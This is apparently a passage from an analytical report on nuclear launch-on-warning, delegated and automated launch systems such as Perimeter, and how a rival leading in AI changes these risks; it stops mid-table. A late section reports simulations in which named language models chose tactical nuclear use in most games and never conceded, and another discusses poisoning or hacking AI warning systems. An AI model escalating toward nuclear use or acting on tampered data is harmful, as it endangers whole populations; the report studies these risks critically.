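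The leader can usually see new silos years before they contain working missiles. If it is considering an attack, it has a reason to strike before those missiles are ready. Until then, the rival can't quickly increase the number of missiles that would survive an attack by spending more money, but it can plan to launch the ones it already has before the attack reaches them.

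## Launching on warning

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors detect incoming missiles but before those missiles land. It appeals to a state whose hidden weapons an AI leader can find, because the leader gains nothing by striking a silo after its missile has left.

*Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a model of an American first strike on China in which no more than two or three Chinese intercontinental missiles survive, even if China fills all of its new silos over the next decade. China has more than 300 of those silos, so by launching on warning it could in principle fire about a hundred times as many missiles. CSIS concludes that without that posture and better warning sensors, the silos would do little for China's second strike.

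Pimpale notes that silos react faster than other launchers and that their communications are the hardest to disrupt, whereas a deep submarine may not receive an order for some time. Launching on warning is therefore most useful for silo-based missiles, which are also the easiest to find.

### From detection to firing

Infrared satellites detect a launch by the heat of the missile's exhaust. Erickson (2025), summarising the Pentagon's annual report on China's military, says that Chinese satellites can reportedly do this within about 90 seconds and that an alert can reach a command centre in three to four minutes. Ground radars then confirm that missiles are coming. The Polish news site Defence24's *Launch on warning* puts the range of Chinese radars at about 4,000 km. A missile that covers 10,000 km in 30 minutes averages about 330 km a minute, so a radar near the target would first detect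 it about 12 minutes before impact.

Officers have to work out whether the attack is real and how large it is, then describe it to the national leader, who consults advisers and decides how to respond. If the leader orders a launch, crews need time to receive the order, check it and fire. McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* that this last stage takes 5 to 15 minutes. The table combines their estimate with the Chinese sensor figures, so it is only a rough guide to any one country.

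| Minutes after the attacker's launch | 30-minute flight | 10-minute flight |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the missile | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Alert reaches the command centre | 4 | 4 |
| Radar near the target confirms | About 18 | Within a few minutes, if a radar faces that way |
| Last moment to give the order | 15 to 25 | 5 at best |
| **Time left to assess and decide** | | |
| Using satellites alone | 11 to 21 | 1 at best |
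| After waiting for radar | 0 to 7 | 1 at best |

Even with a 30-minute flight, a leader who waits for radar confirmation has at most seven minutes to decide, and none if the crews need more than 12 minutes. A state can gain about three minutes for each 1,000 km it moves its radars closer to the attacker.

An attack from a nearby submarine would leave almost no time to launch on warning. Pimpale says a submarine's missile on a low trajectory could cover 2,000 km in ten minutes. China's westernmost silo field is roughly that far from the coast, so an American submarine would have to enter shallow, well-guarded waters to hit it that quickly. Beijing is much more exposed. An attacker could fire at the capital from a submarine and at the silos from the United States, which might kill the leadership 20 minutes before the silos were hit. Whether anyone else could then order a launch would depend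 on what authority the leaders had delegated in advance.

### Russian practice and doctrine

Russia inherited the ability to launch on warning from the Soviet Union. It has early-warning satellites and a network of large radars, some in neighbouring countries, and it keeps much of its land-based force ready to fire within minutes. But for most of 2015 it had no early-warning satellites in service and depended on its radars, which detect missiles from the United States much later in their flight.

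In October 2018, Putin said that Russia would use nuclear weapons only once its warning system had confirmed that missiles were heading for its territory. Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine listed reliable data about a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies among the conditions that could justify nuclear use. The November 2024 revision kept that condition and added a separate one for reliable data about a mass launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons that cross the Russian border.

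Russia's new wording matters because many of those weapons are not nuclear, or could carry either kind of warhead. But it permits a nuclear response without requiring one. Ukraine has since sent hundreds of drones across the border in a single night, and Russia hasn't responded with nuclear weapons. The wording is better evidence of what Russia wants its opponents to fear than of what its officers would do if they had ten minutes to decide.

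### What China is building

For decades China couldn't have launched on warning, because it stored its warheads apart from its missiles. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security regards prompt launch as a major departure from that policy. The Pentagon says China is making progress towards an "early warning counterstrike", in which China would fire back before the enemy's first strike could detonate.

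*Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture* (Logan and Saunders, 2025) found that China had all three elements of a rudimentary launch-on-warning posture: sensors that can detect and track an attack, missiles that can fire at short notice, and a command system that lets leaders make and transmit a decision in time. It also found that China did not appear to have adopted the posture yet. The public evidence supports both findings.

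- **Satellites.** According to Defence24, the Pentagon counted at least one Chinese early-warning satellite in 2019 and at least three in 2022. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, relays a Pentagon estimate that China probably launched two more in 2024 and early 2025. A network of three is so thin that losing one satellite could blind it.
- **Radars.** Logan and Saunders count at least seven large warning radars at six sites. China has been building them since 2009.
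- **Silos.** The Pentagon thinks the 100 or more silos that China has loaded are "very likely intended" for early warning counterstrike, as Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) reports.
- **Exercises.** China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession in December 2024, after a similar test in September 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*.

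China's loaded silos are weaker evidence of a plan to launch on warning than they seem, because a loaded silo contains a missile but not necessarily a warhead. If Kristensen and Korda's count of 34 deployed warheads is right, most of the loaded silos couldn't be used for nuclear retaliation within minutes. If China does plan to fire these missiles on warning, either the count is too low or China intends to fit the warheads in a crisis.

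The exercises are ambiguous too, because a state needs to fire quickly whether it launches on warning, strikes first or retaliates after an attack. *CMPR 2024 Thoughts* (2024), a post on the defence blog Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle, suggested that American intelligence had read an earlier practice launch as a launch-on-warning drill, but cautioned that outsiders couldn't know what the launch was testing.

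China says in its arms-control white paper that it is improving its early warning and rapid response, but does not confirm the Pentagon's claim. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, thinks China is probably adopting the posture and is unsure how much confirmation it will require before a launch. Together, the sensors and silos are good evidence that China wants the option, but much weaker evidence of whether its leaders have decided to rely on it.

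In June 2026, China's defence ministry repeated the country's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, according to *China defends nuclear policy amid scrutiny of arsenal expansion* (Mahmud, 2026). Logan and Saunders argue that launching on warning wouldn't formally break this pledge, because the enemy would already have fired (cited in Asia Times, 2025). But if the warning were false, China would have started a nuclear war while believing it was keeping its pledge.

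Fear of AI may be strengthening China's interest in launching on warning. In November 2026, The New York Times reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies. La Nouvelle Tribune's summary of the findings, *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026), reports that some Chinese military researchers doubt their country's arsenal would survive an American strike guided by AI. Their doubts are not official statements. China also began building its radars and silos before the current wave of AI, so AI can't have been the original reason for them.

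### What an alarm means

How much a leader should trust an alarm depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. Suppose the warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If $\pi$ is the prior probability of an attack on a given day, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.99\,\pi}{0.99\,\pi + 0.001\,(1-\pi)}.$$

With the same sensors, the probability that an alarm signals a real attack is about 0.1% if $\pi$ is one in a million, about 50% if $\pi$ is one in 1,000, and about 91% if $\pi$ is one in 100.

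A daily probability of one in 1,000 amounts to about a 31% chance of attack over a year, so no government would accept that estimate in calm times. A government might accept it in a crisis with a state leading in AI that it thought could disarm it. Fear of a disarming strike raises the estimate because a state able to disarm its rival has a reason to attack that a state facing certain retaliation doesn't.

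The same fear also makes a government willing to fire on weaker evidence of an attack. A government that trusts its submarines to survive can ignore a doubtful alarm, because it can still retaliate if the attack is real. If it expects to keep only two or three missiles, it may decide to launch when the chance of a real attack is 50%, accepting an equal chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

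Crises also make false alarms more common, because there are more exercises, flights and missile tests to misread. If the system gave a false alarm on one day in 100, the 50% chance that an alarm is real would fall to about 9%. Officers under pressure might not make that correction, since nobody knows the false-alarm rate in a kind of crisis that hasn't happened before.

Requiring two different kinds of sensor to agree makes false alarms much rarer. If satellites and radars each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000 and their errors are unrelated, both will do so on the same day only once in a million days. An alarm from both would then be right about half the time if the prior probability of an attack were one in a million, and 99.9% of the time if it were one in 1,000. The chance of detecting a real attack falls only from 99% to 98%. The main drawback is the wait for the radars, which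 takes up to 14 minutes in the example of the 30-minute flight.

US Strategic Command uses this kind of check, known as dual phenomenology, to judge possible missile launches that satellites detect, as the Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3* explains. China has the satellites and radars to do the same, but in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Richter and Tom (2026) think it probably doesn't require the check. Their main evidence is that Chinese researchers are trying to combine data from many sensors into a single verdict, often with AI, which can make it hard to tell which sensors detected anything.

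In the two-sensor example, suppose a shared software flaw causes the radars to give a false alarm one in ten times that the satellites do. If the prior probability of an attack is one in a million, an alarm from both is right only about 1% of the time instead of 50%.

Richter and Tom also cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, in which the main worry was missing real attacks. But they admit they can't judge China's launch rules with high confidence. Engineers publish papers on combining sensor data whether or not commanders check each sensor separately, and China would keep its actual rules secret. Some Chinese officers are clearly aware of the danger of false alarms. An article in the *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, used those of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automating retaliation.

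### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, a training scenario got into the live computers of the North American air-defence command, and its screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Within minutes, officers had checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack.

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's Oko satellite system indicated that the United States had fired five missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack, partly because he expected a real attack to be much larger. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the false alarm.

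On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket that looked like a missile launched from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice hadn't reached the operators. Officers activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before they saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Analysts still disagree about how serious the episode was.

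Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that if Petrov had trusted the machine in 1983, nuclear war could easily have followed. That may be too strong, because his superiors could still have waited for radars to confirm the attack. But Petrov's reasoning would be less reassuring to an officer facing a rival that led in AI. If a handful of precise missiles could destroy the command system and open the way for a disarming strike, a report of five missiles would no longer look like an obvious mistake.

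### Blinding and deceiving the warning system

An attacker can defeat launch on warning by striking too fast for the defender to respond or by disabling the systems it depends on. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to hack a warning system outright, but suggests that a country ahead in AI could exploit software flaws to delay warnings, confuse them or make operators doubt them. He points to Anthropic's Mythos model, which showed in 2026 that AI can find such flaws. A delay of a few minutes might be enough, since a leader who waits for radar has seven at most.

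Reaching a closed military network takes much more than finding flaws in software, and no public evidence shows that anyone has used AI to break into a nuclear warning system. An attacker would also have to rely on their access working at one particular moment, without having tested it on the real system.

Warning software that uses AI would give adversaries new ways to interfere. Developers would have to train it on simulations because there is no large set of real nuclear attacks to use. Horowitz notes that an adversary might hack the system or feed it false signals, and McDonnell and colleagues add that an adversary could tamper with the training data. Chinese analysts worry about this too, and two Chinese military institutes published a study in 2026 on false data that AI amplifies, according to La Nouvelle Tribune.

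An attacker could use false alarms to teach operators to ignore real ones. If the prior probability of an attack on a given day is one in 1,000, raising the false-alarm rate to one day in ten would cut the probability that an alarm is real from 50% to about 1%. But each false alarm might cause the launch the attacker was trying to prevent, so this would be a reckless way to prepare an attack.

The AI leader could also use weapons that give little warning. Richter and Tom point out that cruise missiles and stealth bombers produce much less heat than ballistic missiles, so infrared satellites may not detect them. CSIS cites technical studies in which American cruise missiles did about as much damage to China's silos as a nuclear strike. Cruise missiles fly slowly, but a state that didn't notice them would have no warning on which to launch.

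In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, in southern Russia. Russia didn't treat this as the start of a nuclear attack, probably because it had other radars and Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. It would be much more likely to see a similar attack by the United States that way. Russian doctrine allows nuclear use in response to attacks on sites that its nuclear response depends on, and the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review included a similar warning.

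Even an accidental failure could be dangerous. McDonnell and colleagues give the example of an AI warning system that mistakes a loss of contact with several sensors for an attack. A rival that knew the AI leader was trying to blind it would have good reason to misread an accidental loss of contact in the same way.

### Whether AI could buy time

AI could also make launch on warning safer. Horowitz argues that faster recognition of a launch would give leaders more time to think. The possible gain is small, because the satellites already need only 90 seconds and the alert arrives within four minutes. Speeding up the order would save more time. If better communications and checks cut the crews' time from 15 minutes to five, a leader would gain ten minutes. McDonnell and colleagues see this as a way to reduce risk but warn that automatic transmission would leave little time to stop an order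 sent by mistake.

AI might help most by detecting preparations for an attack hours or days earlier. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, analysts alerted senior officials at least 36 hours after an American aircraft photographed Soviet forces. A government with a day's notice could disperse its launchers and wouldn't have to rely on deciding within minutes whether to launch. But it would also have a new source of false alarms, because a military exercise can look like preparation for war.

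Militaries may use AI to act sooner instead of using the time it saves to think longer. Two researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences, quoted in La Nouvelle Tribune, claim that AI could let the United States cut the time it takes to make nuclear decisions from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. This seems to exaggerate current American plans. Scharre and Depp (2026) say that the Pentagon is giving AI in nuclear operations lower priority than other uses of AI. China might still shorten its own decision time if it believed the claim.

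Horowitz expects that the more a state trusts its second strike, the fewer risks it will take with AI in its nuclear systems. If he is right, the states that an AI leader threatens are the ones most likely to use AI to respond faster. Better warning would then be most useful to governments that already trust their second strike and so need it least.

### Speed, cost and the risk of war

A state that already has warning sensors and keeps warheads on its missiles can adopt launch on warning by changing its rules and drilling its crews, which would probably take weeks or months. China, which had to build the sensors and put missiles on alert, took about 16 years to get from its first large radars to a rudimentary capability. A state with neither satellites nor radars would likely need many years, unless a partner shared its data or technology, as Russia has with China.

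Most of the cost of launching on warning is in the sensors. Once a state has them, launching on warning is much cheaper than building hundreds of extra missiles, but the state has to keep crews on constant duty and warheads ready to fire, which raises the risk of accident or theft. Other countries can see the radars and satellites but not a change in the rules for using them, so a state that wants its posture to deter an attack has to reveal it. China's rapid test launches may have been partly for that purpose.

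An AI leader would have less reason to attack a rival that it expected to fire on warning, but the risk of an accidental war would rise. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, warned of this risk in *China's Nuclear Forces* (2021). The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) urges nuclear states to move away from prompt retaliation altogether. That is sensible advice for a state with safe submarines, but a state that expects to lose nearly all its missiles in a first strike would be giving up its best chance of firing them.

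Most of the extra danger would come during crises. Suppose that in peacetime a state has one false alarm every 1,000 days and launches in response to one in every 1,000 of them. Its chance of starting a war by mistake is then about 0.04% a year. If a severe crisis raised those rates to one false alarm every 100 days and one launch for every 20 false alarms, a month of crisis would carry a risk of about 1.5%, as much as 40 years of peace. These rates are invented, but they show why the state would want its most senior leaders to check every alarm. A missile that reaches the capital in ten minutes could kill those leaders before they finished checking.

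## Delegating or automating the decision to launch

A government that could lose its leaders within ten minutes can decide in advance how its forces will retaliate without them. It can leave sealed orders, give commanders launch authority beforehand (predelegation), build a system that passes that authority to a duty crew under set conditions, or let software launch the missiles on its own.

| Arrangement | What triggers a launch | Who can stop it | Attack it defeats |
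|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed orders | An isolated officer concludes that the government has gone and opens written instructions | The officer and crew | Killing the leaders and cutting off their forces |
| Predelegation | A commander judges that the agreed conditions have arisen | National leaders while they can reach the commander, then the commander and crews | Killing the leaders or cutting their communications, even briefly |
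| Transfer to a duty crew | Sensors and a loss of contact unlock the crew's authority, and the crew decides to fire | National leaders by staying in contact, then the crew | Destroying the capital and the main command posts |
| Full automation | Software concludes that the conditions hold | Anyone able to switch it off in time | The same, plus the death or refusal of the duty crew |

All of these answer an attack on nuclear command and control, and none of them protects a weapon. Suppose an attacker has a probability $D$ of destroying every weapon, and an order to retaliate has a probability $q$ of reaching any that survive. If the two are independent, the chance that the attacker suffers no retaliation is

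$$P = 1 - q(1 - D).$$

In the earlier example of 100 launchers that each face a 99% chance of destruction, $D$ is about 37%. If killing the leaders cuts $q$ to 20%, the attacker escapes retaliation about 87% of the time. Delegation that raises $q$ to 95% would reduce this to about 40%, but no change to the chain of command could bring it below 37%. If a sensing breakthrough raised $D$ to 99%, the attacker would escape at least 99% of the time, whatever $q$ was.

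Delegation is therefore most useful to a state whose weapons are still fairly safe but whose leaders aren't. A state with superior AI might well endanger its rivals' leaders before it endangers their weapons, because a state has far fewer top officials and command posts than launchers, and many of the command posts don't move.

### Sealed orders and predelegation

Britain uses sealed orders. A new prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each missile submarine, and the navy locks them in safes on board. A submarine's commander opens the letter only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government. One reported check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. Accounts of the letters describe four choices: retaliate, don't retaliate, use your own judgement, or put the submarine under an ally's command. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime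 minister leaves office, so an attacker can't learn what earlier ones said.

Britain's letters of last resort cost little, and they are fairly safe because the commander of a submarine that nobody can find can spend days checking whether Britain has been destroyed. The crew of a mobile launcher might have only minutes before a warhead arrived, which is too little time to rule out a broken radio as the reason for losing contact. Letters would be of little use on a submarine that the country leading in AI was already tracking.

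Predelegation works faster, since a commander doesn't have to establish that the whole government is dead. President Eisenhower gave senior American commanders this kind of authority in the late 1950s, in case an attack left no time or means to reach him, and it outlasted his presidency. Horowitz thinks AI could make predelegation attractive again by speeding up conventional war. Leaders who expect to lose within hours might delegate because they doubt they will have time to decide carefully.

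Giving more commanders the authority to launch makes both retaliation and a mistaken launch more likely. If each commander has a 10% chance of surviving an attack with working communications, authorizing ten instead of one raises the chance that at least one can order a launch from 10% to about 65%. But if each has a 0.1% chance of launching by mistake during a crisis, the chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 1%.

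The crew of the Soviet submarine B-59 may have come close to making such a mistake in October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis. American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the submarine to the surface. It carried a nuclear torpedo and had lost contact with Moscow. By some accounts, the captain thought war had begun and wanted to fire the torpedo, but Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer on board, talked him out of it.

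### Perimeter

Most accounts of Perimeter, the Soviet system that entered service in 1985, say that it relied on people, although its nickname, "Dead Hand", suggests a machine that fires by itself. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a system that did nothing until someone activated it. It then used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked its link to the national leadership. If the link was dead, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

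Horowitz's own article adds that the system first sought a response from the General Staff and used rockets to send the launch order. These rockets carried radio transmitters instead of warheads, so the order could reach surviving missile crews after an attack had destroyed the cables and radio masts on the ground. The United States had similar rockets from the 1960s until 1991, but a person had to start the American process.

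Soviet officers who knew the programme disagree about how much of it was automatic. In interviews with American researchers around the end of the Cold War, General Andrian Danilevich said that the military had considered a completely automatic system and rejected it. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, described a system that would launch everything by itself, but only after someone switched it on in a crisis. Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Perimeter, said that a small crew in a deep bunker made the final decision. Horowitz notes that people also dispute whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed the system.

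Yarynich's account is the most convincing, because he knew the system first-hand and because designers studied an automatic version, which could explain why others remembered one. But everyone interviewed was speaking from memory about a secret programme, and no public Soviet document has settled the question.

Perimeter's present condition is even less certain. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system existed and was on duty. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, alluded to the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with Donald Trump, who then announced that he was moving two submarines. Neither Russian statement shows how the system works now, and there is no public evidence that Russia has added AI to it.

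Yarynich argued that Perimeter made war less likely. A Soviet leader who received a doubtful warning could activate the system and wait, knowing that the country would retaliate even if the warning was real and he died. The pressure to launch on warning comes partly from fear that nobody will be alive to give the order later, and Perimeter removed that fear. But leaders also have reason to launch quickly because the missiles may not survive an attack, and Perimeter did not change that.

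An AI leader could also avoid triggering the system by killing the rival's leadership with precise conventional missiles, because the sensors would register no nuclear explosion. The rival could stop requiring an explosion, but that requirement makes a false trigger unlikely. Suppose that in a crisis the sensors have a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly reporting a nuclear explosion, and the link to the leadership has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If these failures are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 100,000. If the AI leader is already cutting communications as part of a conventional war, the chance of a false trigger rises to 1 in 1,000.

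The duty crew is then the last protection. A crew that refused nine out of ten false triggers would bring the chance back to 1 in 10,000. But the crew may not question the machine as much as its designers hope. Horowitz cites experiments by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events that the aid didn't flag, and they followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other indicators that were always right.

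### The proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued on the defence website War on the Rocks that the United States needed its own dead hand. They warned that hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones would leave a president too little time to respond to a first strike. They proposed an AI system that would detect an attack and direct American forces to carry out responses chosen in advance. Their proposal went further than Perimeter as Yarynich described it, because it would not have left the decision to a crew in a bunker.

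The proposal won little support. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre and was keen to use AI almost everywhere else, publicly rejected it within weeks. Schwartz and Horowitz report that nearly all scholars, including those relatively optimistic about automation, see a substantial risk in removing people from decisions about nuclear use.

The main objection is that the system could fail too quickly for anyone to correct it. Schwartz and Horowitz point to the flight-control software that caused fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, and to the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading erased about a trillion dollars of share value in minutes before the market recovered. Machine-learning software would be harder to check than Perimeter's fixed rules, and an enemy could hack it to cause or prevent a launch.

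Lowther and McGiffin were right that warning times are shrinking, but automating the launch decision is a poor answer for the United States. A faster decision would mainly save the 400 missiles in silos. American submarines at sea don't have to fire within minutes, so the country needs someone with the authority to order a launch who survives an attack and can reach them. Airborne command posts and a clear line of succession can provide that without letting software start a war.

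ChinaTalk's podcast discussion *Nukes and AI* includes the argument that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States doesn't.

### Which states will take risks with AI

Horowitz predicts that the more a state trusts its second strike, the fewer risks it takes with AI, which would explain this contrast. AI offers speed and endurance but sacrifices some reliability. A confident state gains little from the extra speed and would put a working system at risk, while a state that expects to lose its leaders or weapons may prefer unreliable software to no retaliation at all. He suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would be more tempted than the United States. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, similarly expect automated launch decisions to appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

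The United States fits the prediction well. It trusts its submarines, and its officials have been unenthusiastic about using AI in the core of the nuclear system. In 2016, the head of the Air Force's nuclear command said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 bomber, particularly because it would carry nuclear weapons.

The Soviet Union fits the theory only if confidence in the second strike includes confidence in the command system as well as the weapons. It had thousands of warheads in the 1980s, far more than an attacker could have been sure of destroying, but its leaders feared that a sudden strike on Moscow would kill them. Horowitz attributes Russia's current interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons such as Poseidon to its conventional weakness, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is plausible, but conventional weakness is a different cause from doubt about the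 second strike, and a theory that allows either cause is harder to disprove.

China fits Horowitz's prediction least well. For decades its second strike was among the least secure of any major nuclear state, which gave it strong reasons to delegate the decision to launch. It apparently didn't, and responded instead by keeping its warheads in storage under tight central control. Its recent interest in using AI to combine warning data fits the prediction better, but that interest has grown while its arsenal has become more secure.

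Britain doesn't fit the theory neatly either. Its whole retaliation may depend on one submarine, and its capital is small and easy to destroy, yet it relies on handwritten letters. The British presumably trust that submarine to stay hidden, which would make their choice consistent with the theory. If AI made it possible to track the submarine, Britain would become a much better test of the theory.

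Horowitz recognises that leaders' wish to stay in control works against the prediction. Leaders generally avoid limiting their own options in a conflict, and armed forces want weapons they can control. Perimeter and the British letters both take effect only when leaders can no longer give orders, so leaders give up no control while alive. No state is publicly known to have built a system that could start a nuclear war without the approval of a leader who was alive and in contact. This record suggests that fear for the second strike has so far persuaded governments only to prepare for retaliation when their leaders can't order it, a much smaller step than Horowitz's theory would allow.

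Autocrats might be more willing to automate further. Horowitz argues that they often distrust their own officers, who might refuse an order to launch or turn their weapons on the regime. This makes predelegation unattractive, and software that needs fewer people could look safer. But the ruler would still have to trust the people who wrote and maintained the software, and disloyal engineers would be no easier to identify and remove than disloyal officers.

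The timing of the threat could matter as much as the type of government. In Horowitz's model, users first trust a new technology too much, then too little after it disappoints them, and finally about as much as it deserves. The danger is greatest when a military is enthusiastic enough to deploy a system that still has serious flaws. A rival that suddenly discovered that the country ahead in AI could kill its leaders would buy software in a hurry, probably at that stage.

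### Whether automated threats work

Automation might also make a state's threats more believable. A threat of nuclear war against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. That risk doesn't affect a computer's decision unless someone programs it to. Handing the decision to a computer resembles throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken, an image that goes back to Thomas Schelling.

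Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain, with 800 members of the public in September 2023, about 1,060 in February 2024, and 117 members of parliament in October 2024. Participants read that in 2030 Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin had threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, people kept control of the launch. In the other, Russia's AI would launch automatically if its sensors detected a NATO attack, and British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on.

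Each member of the public read one version. The researchers showed the members of parliament both versions, in random order, to get more data from a small sample.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | Members of parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO attacked | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change, about 39% either way |
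| Willingness to back down | Up: strong opposition to attacking rose from 10.9% to 20% | Same direction, not significant | Up: support for attacking fell by about 9 points |
| Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons by accident | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant change |

The results for members of parliament are puzzling, since automation made them more willing to back down without making the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members were less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, or thought that voters would more easily forgive them for yielding to something so new. Both explanations are guesses made after the results came in. A 9-point change among 117 people also amounts to only about ten or eleven members, so another sample could easily give a different figure.

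In their later summary, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects meaningful but modest. Even in the 2023 sample, between 42% and 47% of the public supported attacking Russian forces. The experiment also removed the hardest problem for a real government, convincing its enemy that the machine exists. Answering a survey is also very different from deciding whether to risk London.

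The scenario concerns an aggressor trying to keep what it has seized, not a state afraid for its second strike. The state leading in AI would readily believe that its rival wanted to retaliate after a nuclear attack but would doubt whether it could, and automation doesn't help with that if the weapons have been destroyed. The finding is more relevant to threats that sound excessive, such as threatening nuclear retaliation for conventional strikes on mobile launchers or for a cyberattack on the command system. Schwartz and Horowitz think automation might make those threats more credible too, but they didn't test this.

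### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also had language models make the decisions themselves. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

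In the simulation, Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, or went further, in 86% of its appearances, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Deliberate all-out war was rare. Gemini chose it once, by the fourth turn of a scenario built around fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulation randomly replaced its choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when losing. Opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks.

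GPT-5.2 rarely went as far as tactical nuclear use in open-ended games, but did so in every game with a time limit. A model that looked cautious in tests without a deadline could therefore behave very differently in the few minutes before missiles land.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put single multiple-choice questions to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

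The gap between 1.9% and 79% is partly due to a difference in how the two figures were counted. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 1.9% chance on each turn would add up to about 26% over a game. The rest of the gap is probably because Payne's models faced an opponent that was also escalating, in games that one side had to win.

The models were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same crisis question five times with the options in a different order, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike led three models to recommend nuclear options more often.

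These results are a good reason not to let a general-purpose language model decide anything about nuclear weapons, but they are weak evidence of what states would do. Payne's percentages rest on only about 14 appearances per model. The models played characters in a story, with no real population at risk, and newer models have since overtaken them. A government that automated retaliation would more likely write a few fixed rules, as the Soviet designers did, than use a language model. The more realistic danger is that officials use such models to summarise a crisis or draft options, and that a small change in wording alters the advice without anyone noticing.

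### Pledges of human control

In a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people in charge of decisions on nuclear use. The United States also promised, in its Nuclear Posture Review that year, to keep a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. Biden and Xi reached an agreement on human control in 2024, but Schwartz and Horowitz call it informal, and it has no definitions, inspections or penalties.

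Sources disagree about whether Russia has pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear use. Schwartz and Horowitz say that it hasn't. Jensen and colleagues list it, along with India and Pakistan, among seven nuclear states that have said "in some form" that humans will remain in control. They probably differ over what counts as a pledge. Russia's published doctrine says that the president decides on nuclear use, which implies human control but doesn't promise to keep machines out of the decision. A rival trying to judge what Russia might build would be safer assuming that it has made no pledge.

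The wording of these promises matters less than it seems, because Perimeter, as Yarynich described it, would satisfy most of them. A person in a bunker makes the final decision, but sensors determine when, and they supply nearly everything that person knows. A pledge that a human will press the button also permits AI in the warning system that prompts the human to press it. The American wording is better in this respect because it covers informing a decision as well as executing it.

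Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep its word, and cite the Dead Hand as a precedent. A related problem, according to Horowitz, is that the states least sure of their second strike have the most reason to stay out of an agreement. The pledges so far come mostly from governments that had little wish to automate. China is the important exception, and its promise would become more informative if Beijing concluded that American AI could kill its leaders and find its missiles.

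### Speed, bluffing and the risk of war

| Arrangement | Time to adopt | Main cost | What others can see | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed orders | Days | Almost nothing | That the orders exist, if the state says so | A crew mistakes a long silence for the end of its country |
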